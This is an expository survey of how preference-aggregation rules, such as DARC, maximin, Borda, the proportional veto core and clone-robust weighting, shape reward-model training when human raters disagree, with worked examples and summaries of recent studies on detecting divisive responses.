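In the score example, C wins by 5.0 to 4.6 at $\rho = 0.1$, as before. The two averages are so close that a risk aversion of about 0.02 would change the winner. At $\rho = 1$, D falls to 3.4.

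Zou and colleagues prove that $V$ is also a kind of worst-case average. It is what the average rating would be with a less favourable mix of raters than the sample, plus a penalty for moving too far from the sample. In the worst case for D at $\rho = 0.1$, 82% of raters give it a 3, instead of the actual 70%.

They also test two variants. One considers only responses whose average is within a set limit of their value. The other, DARC-ε, takes all responses whose value is close to the best and chooses the one with the least spread in its ratings.

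#### Results with human raters

In the main human test, people rated responses to MT-Bench, a set of general-purpose prompts, on a ten-point scale. The comparison method chose the candidate response with the highest average score. Spread is the standard deviation of the ratings that different people gave the same response.

| Method | Average, all prompts | Spread, all prompts | Average, most disputed fifth | Spread, most disputed fifth |
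|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 7.56 | 0.67 | 7.62 | 1.00 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 8.18 | 0.74 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 8.34 | 0.65 |

DARC both reduced disagreement and raised the average. No rule can beat one that correctly picks the response with the highest average, so the comparison method must have picked some responses whose estimated scores were too high, and DARC avoided some of those errors. Another method, which penalises unusual responses and ignores disagreement, did almost as well as basic DARC over all prompts, with an average of 7.82 and a spread of 0.61. DARC's advantage was clearer on the most disputed fifth of prompts, where the other method averaged 7.81 with a spread of 0.85.

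Even those prompts were not very contested. Their spread was 1.00, well below the 3.2 for D in the score example, where the camps are seven points apart. The test shows that DARC can find responses people rate more evenly on ordinary tasks, but it gives little evidence of how DARC would perform with sharply opposed camps.

DARC works best with several human ratings of every candidate, which aren't available when a chatbot is in use. As a substitute, Zou and colleagues reword each response in several ways and measure how much a reward model's score changes. People tended to disagree more on prompts with larger changes, with a rank correlation of 0.65, or 0.41 after allowing for length and average score. But rewording a response against police funding doesn't change its position, so a reward model that consistently scored that position highly would show little variation, however much people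 disagreed about it.

### How much power a small camp should have

A rule that protects every camp can let a very small camp decide the result. Suppose 95% of raters rate an answer 5, the other 5% rate it 2, and everyone rates a refusal 3. Maximin selects the refusal because its lowest camp rating is 3, while the answer's is 2. Bridging with stated groups also selects the refusal if a 3 counts as approval.

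The proportional veto core chooses the answer. The 5% prefer half the pool to the answer, but their share of the raters plus that share of the pool is only 55%, which is too little to block it. The 95% can easily block the refusal. DARC also chooses the answer at a risk aversion of $\rho = 1$, scoring it 4.3 against 3 for the refusal, and switches to the refusal only when $\rho$ reaches about 3.

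Whether a small camp should have a veto depends on its reasons. In the college-aid example, maximin selects the answer that mentions Pell Grants because low-income students rate the alternative at only 3, and it would do so however few of those students there were. But the answer that blames the other party in an election has the same ratings, so maximin would select that too, even if the partisans were 1% of raters. A proportional veto limits this danger by giving less protection to small groups, including those with good reasons.

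A camp can also gain by exaggerating its complaints. In the two-camp example with ratings of 5, 4 and 1, suppose B's supporters rate the compromise, C, at 3 instead of their honest 4. Maximin training would then produce B 20% of the time and C 80%, because that mix gives both camps a reported average of 3.4. By their honest ratings, B's supporters would rise from an average of 4 to 4.2, while the other camp would fall from 4 to 3.4.

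### Who defines the camps

Maximin training and bridging with stated groups protect only the groups the developer chooses. Suppose the developer in the score example sorts raters by age, and each age group has the same 30–70 split. D then averages 5.1 in every group and C averages 5, so maximin chooses D, although 70% of raters give it a 3. If the developer sorted raters by their views instead, maximin would choose C.

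Using more groups makes it harder to overlook a camp but leaves fewer raters in each group. Suppose a response has 80% approval in all of 20 groups, and the developer asks five people from each. The chance that at least one group will show approval of 40% or less by luck is about 70%. A rule based only on the lowest result will therefore often give a good response a low score.

Chooi and colleagues consider the proportional veto core more general because it protects every possible coalition, including ones nobody has named. DARC doesn't need named groups either. Instead, both methods need more data from raters, either rankings of many responses or several ratings of each one.

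### Whether the winner will be bland

The refusal example also shows that these rules can favor evasive responses. A refusal may offend nobody, and maximin ranks it above any answer that one camp rates lower. The problem is smaller when the pool contains a good compromise. In the police example, a refusal that everyone rated at 3 would lose to C, which everyone rates at 4. Stray and colleagues' standard of maximum equal approval likewise requires approval to be high as well as even.

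A developer can also treat support from every camp as a minimum requirement and use another rule to choose among the responses that meet it. Because the core may contain many responses, Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest Borda score. This rules out the responses that camps can block, but the chosen response need not be the least offensive of the rest.

Zou and colleagues give an example of a cautious answer that people preferred to a forceful one. The prompt asked whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, violates Americans' rights. One answer argued that it does, and five raters scored it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. The answer DARC chose explained the agency's legal basis and acknowledged the debate, and the same five raters scored it 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. One of them found it "a bit robotic" but more trustworthy. The example is weak evidence, because the paper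 gives the second average as 7.6 when the scores average 7.2, and the passage contains a stray citation marker from a chatbot.

### The winner under each rule

The three-camp and two-camp examples give only rankings, which aren't enough to determine a winner by mean score or maximin. With the ratings of 5, 4 and 1 used earlier for the two-camp example, C would win under both rules. The proportional veto core needs only rankings, and in the three-camp example it contains only C, because the 35% who rank A last can just block it. They prefer two of the three responses to A, and 35% plus 66.7% is 101.7%, slightly over the 100% they must exceed.

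| Rule | Three-camp example | Two-camp example | Score example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | A | A | C |
| Borda | C | A | C |
| Maximal lottery | C | A | C |
| Mean score | Needs ratings | Needs ratings | D |
| Maximin | Needs ratings | Needs ratings | C |
| Proportional veto core | C | C | C |

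## How the set of candidate responses changes the winner

The examples so far have had two or three responses. A language model can write many more, and adding one can change the winner even if the added response has no chance of winning and nobody changes their mind about the others. Borda scores are especially sensitive to this because they average a response's results against all the other candidates.

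### Slightly worse copies

Suppose the pool in the three-camp example also contains a copy of A with a clumsy opening sentence. Everyone finds it slightly worse than A, so every rater ranks it just below A:

| Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, copy of A, C, B |
| 35% | B, C, A, copy of A |
| 25% | C, A, copy of A, B |

Adding the copy gives A an opponent that it beats 100% to 0%, which raises A's Borda score from 52.5% to 68.3%. C's score falls slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. A now wins, although C still beats every other response head to head. Before the copy was added, training with an optimisation strength of 10 made the chatbot give C 94% of the time. With the copy, and a starting model that gives all four responses equally often, the chatbot gives A about 90% of the time.

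If raters split evenly between A and the copy, both score 51.7% and C keeps its lead. A overtakes C only if more than 80% of raters prefer A to the copy.

But copies can change the winner even when raters split evenly between them. In the earlier example with a divisive, a broadly liked and a plain response, the broadly liked one won with an average of 65% to the divisive one's 60%. With two extra copies of the divisive response, each version of it averages 55% and the broadly liked response averages 52.5%. The broadly liked response led because it beat the plain one by 90% to 10%, and that comparison now counts for only a quarter of its average, down from half.

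Adding a copy of a compromise response can also help the compromise win. In the two-camp example, adding a slightly worse copy of C, the compromise, raises C's score from 50% to 66.7%, which puts it ahead of A, whose score stays at 60%.

Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common, because a language model tends to give the same few answers with different wording, order or length. A developer can find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect. The number of versions of an answer in the pool depends on how the developer sampled and filtered responses, and may have little to do with what raters want.

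### Weak candidates

A poor response can have the same effect as a copy. Suppose the pool in the two-camp example also contains N, a vague response that each camp ranks above only the other camp's favourite:

| Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, C, N, B |
| 40% | B, C, N, A |

Everyone prefers C to N, so C's Borda score is the average of 40%, 60% and 100%, or 66.7%. A still scores 60% because it beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. The compromise, C, therefore wins the Borda count even though a majority ranks A first. With an optimisation strength of 10 and equal starting probabilities, the chatbot goes from giving A 93% of the time to giving C about 90% of the time.

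C wins as long as N is in the pool more than half as often as each of the other responses.

With enough weak candidates, a compromise can beat a very large majority's favourite. If the camps are 90% and 10%, A scores 90%, and nine responses like N are enough to give C 90.9%. Someone who agrees with Maskin could defend this result, since the 10% rank A below nine poor responses and so probably dislike it strongly. But everyone ranked the slightly worse copy of C in the same place as N, so rankings alone can't show whether a response between C and A is poor or just another version of C.

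### Which rules depend on the pool

Other rules react differently to the same additions. The table shows the winners with the extra response in the pool.

| Rule | Three camps, with a worse copy of A | Two camps, with N |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | A | A |
| Borda | A (was C) | C (was A) |
| Maximal lottery | C | A |
| Proportional veto core | A and C (was only C) | C |

The veto core changes because the 35% of raters who could barely block A now prefer only two of the four responses to it. Their share of the raters plus the share of responses they prefer to A falls from 101.7% to 85%, so they can no longer block it.

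First-choice voting can fail in the opposite way, because copies divide a response's support. If A's supporters in the three-camp example split evenly between its versions, each version gets 20% and B wins with 35%.

A maximal lottery always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, so a new response can't change the result unless it beats or ties with that winner. Majority labels give the same protection. When there is no Condorcet winner, adding an exact copy of a response still doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change its probabilities, no matter how similar they are.

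Under the maximin rule, as with an average of ratings, a response's score doesn't depend on the other responses in the pool, provided raters score each response on its own merits. But a developer who uses comparisons partly decides the winner by choosing which responses to compare.

### Giving near-duplicates less weight

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard Bradley–Terry training is not robust to near-duplicate responses. They call a method robust if adding a response very similar to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and barely changes the other scores.

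Their solution gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. A program turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text as a point in space. A response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other candidate.

For example, in a square with sides of length 1, candidates at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third candidate, at (0.9, 1), changes these weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. The third candidate and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the third had alone. The closer the copy is to the original, the less the combined weight changes.

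Training then multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both responses. If $w(y)$ is the weight of response $y$, the reward model minimizes

$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

where the last term is a small penalty on large scores. The scores then follow a weighted version of the Borda score, in which beating a response counts in proportion to that response's weight.

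This corrects the result in the example with three versions of the divisive response. If the three versions share a weight of one-third, and the broadly liked and plain responses have one-third each, the broadly liked response scores 60% and the divisive ones score 56.7% each, the same as without the copies. These scores count a response's comparison with itself as a tie.

The weighting doesn't correct the three-camp example. If A and its worse copy each have a weight of one-sixth, A still beats C by 60% to 58.3%. The proof assumes that raters choose almost at random between nearly identical responses, but in this example everyone notices the clumsy sentence in the copy. Real raters are probably somewhere in between, since a small difference can be easy to see when two responses are otherwise the same.

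The weights don't solve the problem of weak candidates either, because a poor response, such as an odd or garbled one, may have no close neighbours in the pool and so could get a large weight.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average score until the researchers added near-duplicates, after which descriptions focused on art scored highest. With weighted training, adding the near-duplicates hardly changed the averages. They designed the test to show that the problem can occur, and do not claim to know how often it does.

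The method also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer has to specify when responses count as close, instead of detecting duplicates. A measure that mostly reflects wording could fail on contested prompts. It would treat two responses about police funding as duplicates if they used nearly the same words to reach opposite conclusions, and as distinct if they made the same argument in different styles.

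### When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

The other responses in the pool can even affect how a reward model ranks two responses that all raters rank the same way, because all the model's scores depend on the same parameters. In the earlier example of a model that scored responses only by length, this happened because the model couldn't reproduce any rater's ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can happen even when the model could reproduce each rater's ranking.

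The proof concerns linear reward models, which multiply each feature of a response by a fixed weight and add up the results. It assumes that each rater also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, and that the developer knows every rater's full ranking. It covers the Bradley–Terry penalty and a wide range of others.

In an invented example of the reversal, two-thirds of raters care only about helpfulness and one-third care only about safety. The pool has four responses, and the last column gives their scores from the best-fitting linear model, with W set to zero.

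| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| X | 21 | 71 | −0.01 |
| Y | 30 | 40 | 0.46 |
| Z | 80 | 20 | 0.87 |

Every rater prefers X to W because X is better on both qualities. The model still scores X lower because it has learned to subtract 0.014 for each point of safety, although no rater dislikes safety.

In every comparison except the one between W and X, two-thirds of raters prefer the more helpful response, which is also the less safe one. The model can therefore predict the majority's choices either by rewarding helpfulness or by penalising safety. Training also fits the size of each majority, which is the same in all these comparisons, so the best scores rise in fairly even steps from W to Y to Z. Penalising safety fits this pattern better, because safety falls by 30 points and then 20, while helpfulness rises by 10 and then 50. Ranking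 W and X in the wrong order adds little error, because they are so similar that the model predicts a nearly even split in either order.

If X were five points better than W on both qualities, the model would rank it above W. The reversal matters more for responses that raters have never seen. If a response had a helpfulness of 25 and a safety of 90, every rater would prefer it to W, but the model would score it 0.27 lower.

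Ge and colleagues use a similar construction with three responses and a near-copy of each. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof contains an incorrect value, but that the proof still establishes the result once that value is corrected.

Ge and colleagues prove that no linear method using only the majority's choice on each pair can always respect unanimous preferences. They propose a rule that follows the Copeland order as closely as a linear model allows but never reverses a unanimous preference.

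#### More flexible reward models

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that such reversals can still occur with more flexible reward models, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

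The examples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree $d$, the pool has $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for a linear model and 112 for degree 10. This suggests that reversals are harder to produce in a more flexible model.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare the overall size of a model's weights to a budget. When raters disagree, training penalizes large score gaps because some raters will always choose the lower-scoring response. The model therefore divides a limited amount of separation between scores among all the comparisons. Common types of comparison, and those between very different responses, influence this division most.

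A developer may be able to prevent reversals by changing the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model always respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every possible combination of feature differences evenly, all the differences are the same size, and at least two raters value the features differently. Rescaling the differences is easy, but covering every combination may mean collecting more data. Even then, the model can go against majority preferences.

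Nasipuri and colleagues instead keep the comparisons unchanged and alter the training, penalising a linear model for going against unanimous or majority preferences. On real data from a deliberation exercise, this reduced such violations by about 16% compared with a linear Bradley–Terry model. The figure combines both types of violation, so it does not show how often the Bradley–Terry model reversed a unanimous preference.

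Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimity is rare when many people judge the same responses. They think their results matter more when the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. When the raters are people divided into camps, the more important risk may be that a reward model learns to penalise a quality both camps value, because responses with more of it happened to lose in the pool of candidates.

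### How varied generated responses are

A response must also be in the candidate pool to win. In the three-camp example, if the language model never writes C, A wins, and the raters cannot show that most of them would have preferred C to either of the other responses.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared what people prefer with what language models write. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. For each prompt, people chose among four responses: an ordinary one from Llama 3.3 and three selected ones, of which one was balanced and two expressed opposite values. The analysis covered two contrasts from research on global values, secular versus traditional values and self-expression versus survival (an emphasis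 on economic and physical security).

People within each country varied widely in the values they preferred. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and the range of their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain such a consistent lean.

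Drawing more samples from the same model didn't add much variety in values. A set of four responses included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably help, because a model can choose different words and still express the same values.

The researchers got better results by prompting a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%. One model prompted this way gave better training data for learning different values than ordinary samples from all 21 models. The researchers then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons.

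The study measured how often one side's responses were missing, but not how often compromises were missing. Its results therefore suggest that an ordinary pool of candidate responses may contain many versions of one side's favourite and none of the other's. Such a pool can also make a divisive response look broadly acceptable, because the people who dislike it have no better option.

A more varied pool of responses doesn't always help the compromise, C. Suppose that asking for diverse values adds more extreme versions of A and B to the two-camp example, and that everyone prefers each original to its extreme version. If each camp still prefers its own side's extreme version to C, A wins with a Borda score of 70%, while B gets 55% and C gets 50%. If both camps prefer C to the extreme versions, C wins with 75% to A's 70%.

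## Whether the collected data can show that a response is divisive

A developer who wants a broadly acceptable response has to know which responses divide raters. The usual data are comparisons, often one per rater, with no record of who made each one. Such data can look the same whether raters are sharply divided or don't care.

### Two populations with the same comparisons

Suppose raters compare responses A and B, and each wins half the time. This could happen because every rater finds both equally acceptable and picks at random, or because half the raters love A and detest B while the other half feel the opposite. The responses are divisive only in the second case, but the win rates are the same in both.

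The same problem arises when only one response is divisive. In the earlier example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Raters split 50–50 between them, and would still do so if the two responses swapped values, so the comparisons don't show which response is divisive. A rule that uses only this result can't reliably pick the response that everyone values equally.

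Inconsistency in raters' choices doesn't help show that a response is divisive. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, half the raters pick the divisive response with probability $\sigma(\eta)$ and the other half with probability $\sigma(-\eta)$, so it is picked 50% of the time on average at any comparison sharpness $\eta$.

Comparisons with other responses can sometimes show that a response is divisive. Suppose raters split evenly between responses A and B, everyone prefers a third response, C, to A, and only half prefer C to B. If each rater's preferences are consistent, half of the raters must rank B first of the three and the other half must rank it last.

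In other cases, even unlimited comparisons are not enough. Suppose half of one population favours moving money from the police and half opposes it, and nobody cares how long a response is. In a second population, half the raters prefer long responses and half prefer short ones, and nobody cares about police funding. If raters without a preference pick at random, every comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, so the data can't show that a response taking a side on police funding is divisive in the first population but not in the second.

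*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Like the earlier work on linear reward models, it assumes that each rater values a response by a weighted sum of its features. One comparison per rater is enough to find the average weights, but not how much the weights vary between raters.

The first half of that result seems to conflict with the earlier point that comparisons can't show which response has the higher average value, a point *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also makes. The difference arises because Ge and colleagues assume that every rater has the same total strength of preference and that the developer can find a pair of responses for any combination of feature differences. A student who cares little about Pell Grants must then care more about something else, and comparisons that trade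 one against the other show how much. But real raters may differ in their total strength of preference.

### Noise, camps and hidden ties

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates three explanations for a divided result. Raters may waver, they may belong to lasting camps, or they may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. The paper proves that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish these explanations unless the result is unanimous.

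Let choosing A count as +1 and choosing B as −1. If a rater answered the same question many times, the average answer would be a number $m$ between −1 and +1. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, $\tau$, as the variance of $m$ across raters. It is zero if all raters waver equally, and largest if each rater always gives the same answer. They show that a developer can measure it by asking some raters the same question twice:

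$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two different raters disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one rater gives two different answers. Three populations that all choose A over B by 60% to 40% show how this works:

| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater changes answer | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0 |
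| 20% always pick A, 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% | 0.16 |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0.96 |

Asking each rater the same question more than once reveals the camps in the last population, but it can't distinguish a rater who has no preference from one whose preference wavers. Letting raters abstain can distinguish those two, but it can't separate wavering from lasting camps. A developer therefore needs both repeated questions and an option to abstain.

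The method assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first. If raters remember what they chose and repeat it, they will look more consistent than they are, and the developer will overestimate the split.

Showing that a response is divisive also requires many answers per pair of responses. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary comparisons of each pair, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with an option to abstain. Only the combination of all three reliably distinguished noise, lasting disagreement and hidden ties. For 95% confidence about a single pair as easy to classify as those in the simulations, their formal guarantee requires about 36,000 ordinary comparisons and 9,100 repeats. Datasets such as HelpSteer2 have three to five annotators per pair, so a developer could more easily estimate lasting disagreement for a whole topic than for one pair.

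### Asking for more information

Asking each rater for two different comparisons can also reveal camps. In the example about politics and length, each comparison could be between a response in favour of the police cuts and one against them. Every rater in the politically divided population would pick the same side both times, while only half would in the other population.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the full distribution of raters' weights, under the assumptions described above. One comparison per rater is enough if raters answer only when they have a strong preference. A developer who knows the distribution can subtract a penalty for disagreement among raters from a response's average value. If the penalty is half the standard deviation, the response worth 2 to everyone scores 2, and the one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half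 scores 1.5.

The developer doesn't need to know who the raters are, only which ratings came from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't keep even this information.

#### Choosing the best of three

Another option is to show raters three responses and ask for the best one. Suppose half the raters rank A over C over B, and the other half rank B over C over A. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But none of these raters would choose C as the best of three, whereas a third of raters would if the six rankings were equally common.

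The developer can work out the rankings from these answers, because

$$P(A \succ C \succ B) = P(C \succ B) - P(C \text{ is best})$$

In the first population, this gives 50% minus 0%, so half the raters rank C between A and B. Swapping A and B in the calculation gives the other half, so C is everyone's second choice. A developer who only counted how often each response was chosen would miss this and rank C last.

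*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to larger pools. It assumes that raters' values for the responses follow a joint normal distribution, so raters who like one response can be more or less likely to like another. The paper proves that two-way comparisons can't identify this distribution but best-of-three choices can, apart from changes to the scale that don't affect anyone's choices. The normal distribution simplifies the mathematics but fits poorly when raters form two distant camps with few people in between.

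An and Du describe a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues about direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Chidambaram and colleagues also conclude that two-way comparisons may not be enough to separate groups with different preferences, and they call for richer feedback.

#### Response times and rating scales

Developers could also record how long raters take to choose. Halpern and colleagues cite two 2026 papers by Federico Echenique and others that use response times as evidence of how strongly people prefer one option. People tend to decide faster when they see a large difference, so if raters split 50–50, quick decisions would suggest opposing camps, while slow ones would suggest indifference. But decision time also depends on how long the responses are and how carefully raters read them, so developers would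 have to allow for both.

Ratings show spread more directly. The response worth 2 to everyone gets only 2s, while the divisive one gets equal numbers of 3s and 1s. One anonymous rating per person is enough to see the difference if people use the scale the same way. If half the raters are generous and half are strict, every response will show a spread even if everyone agrees on which is better. Anonymous ratings also can't show whether the people who dislike A are the ones who like B.

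Ratings can show that a response is divisive only if the scale is fine enough. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each have 60% approval. On a finer scale, opinions about abortion might cluster at the extremes and opinions about traffic near the middle.

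They also tested how many people a developer needs to ask. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The researchers used answers from up to 20 of them to predict the distribution of answers among the other 19. One method moved the observed distribution towards a prior guess, and the other used a model trained on earlier questions. The two methods performed almost equally well with yes-or-no answers. To match the first method, the trained model needed about 44% fewer people with a 5-point scale and 54% fewer with an 11-point scale.

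The simple method discards information that the trained model can use. When it estimates how many people would give a score of 2 or less, it uses only whether each rater did so, not whether the others gave a 3 or a 5. However, the test had few participants, all from one country, and they answered survey questions instead of rating chatbot responses.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to recover disagreement from ordinary comparisons. In their method, distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. If raters prefer $y$ to $z$, the penalty is

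$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The other version chooses a fixed set of evenly spaced scores and predicts a probability for each. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the chance that a random score for $y$ exceeds a random score for $z$, with ties counted as half.

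A response with a large spread has win rates closer to 50% than one with the same mean and a smaller spread. Suppose two responses both have a mean of 0, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.5. Against a response with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the first wins 69% of the time and the second 92%. Against a response with a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation of 0.5, they win 31% and 8% of the time. The model can therefore estimate a large spread when a response loses to weaker responses and beats stronger ones more often than expected.

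This method doesn't work for the two populations at the start of this section, because if every comparison is 50–50, equal means fit the data perfectly whatever the spreads are. It also treats raters' scores for two responses as independent, which they are not if the same people like A and dislike B. A large spread can come from careless raters as well as from groups of raters who disagree.

The overall size of the spreads is arbitrary too, because doubling all the means and standard deviations wouldn't change any predicted choice. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains, for a related model, that choices between two responses determine the gap between their scores only relative to the noise.

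Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore measure the spread in relative terms, using explained variance:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average of } s^2}$$

An $r^2$ of 1 would mean that the responses account for all the variation in scores. Lower values mean that more of the variation comes from factors missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was.

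#### The 2023 results

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters had picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input didn't include which of the two criteria raters had used. With the mean-and-deviation version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions thus detected conflicting judgments in the combined data.

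The researchers then tested whether the spread could help a reward model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they compared the scores of a safe and a harmful response. The low-quantile method ranks each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores, much like the risk-averse re-ranking described earlier.

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
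|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version nearly halved the standard model's rate but lost two percentage points in helpfulness. The distributional models did worse than the standard one when they ranked responses by mean score, so the benefit came from avoiding responses with very low possible scores. But the conflict in these data came from two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show that the method can detect camps among people who follow the same instructions.

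### Disagreement in real preference data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested this on disagreements between annotators. The researchers obtained the individual judgments for two datasets that had previously been public only with the judgments combined. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including the disputed ones that its developers had removed. Most of the prompts came from real users.

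According to the 2024 preprint of the study, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where they had only slight preferences. In 74 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs, or about 15%, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair could have more than one cause.

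| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

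Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects differences between people rather than annotators' mistakes. But the table shows that much of it concerns style. A person who prefers short answers may be only mildly annoyed by a long one, so disagreements about style don't show that the losing response is unacceptable to anyone. Political viewpoint isn't one of the ten causes, although disagreements about safety and refusals may involve values.

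The amount of disagreement also doesn't show that annotators belong to groups with different preferences. If four annotators each independently pick the better response 80% of the time, at least one will disagree with the others in 59% of cases. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, and what they found is evidence that many preferences were reasonable. They didn't report whether the same annotators would make the same choices again.

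#### How reward models and AI judges treat split judgments

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on these datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained some on the majority's choice and others on every annotator's choice. They also tested an AI judge, a language model that compares two responses and can declare a tie. The table shows the results for MultiPref. Confidence is the average probability the reward model gives to the response it prefers.

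| Annotators' judgments | Confidence, majority labels | Confidence, all labels | AI judge picks a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 73% |
| Agreed on a tie | 66% | 58% | 43% |
| Disagreed | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| Disagreed strongly | 82% | 69% | 76% |

If annotators split two against two, a model that predicted their choices correctly would have a confidence of 50%. The reward models were about as confident when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on all the judgments made the models less confident overall but didn't help them recognise disputed pairs. The gap in confidence was slightly larger on HelpSteer2, where the majority-trained model averaged 75% when annotators agreed and 72% when they disagreed. The AI judge picked a winner in 65% and 57% of those cases.

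AI judges also favoured particular ways of handling disputed prompts. When annotators disagreed about whether the chatbot should answer or refuse, the judge preferred the answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. For ambiguous requests, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked for clarification. A developer who replaced human raters with a judge like this one would record a clear preference in many cases where human raters would be split, though newer judges may behave differently.

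#### Retesting the distributional method

The researchers also tested whether reward models could identify disputed pairs. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random undisputed one, so guessing gives 0.5. For models that output a single score, the result was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

The distributional method from 2023 scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2. It predicted which response annotators preferred with 53% and 57% accuracy, compared with 65–68% for the Bradley–Terry models. Its good results on mixed instructions therefore didn't carry over to ordinary disagreement.

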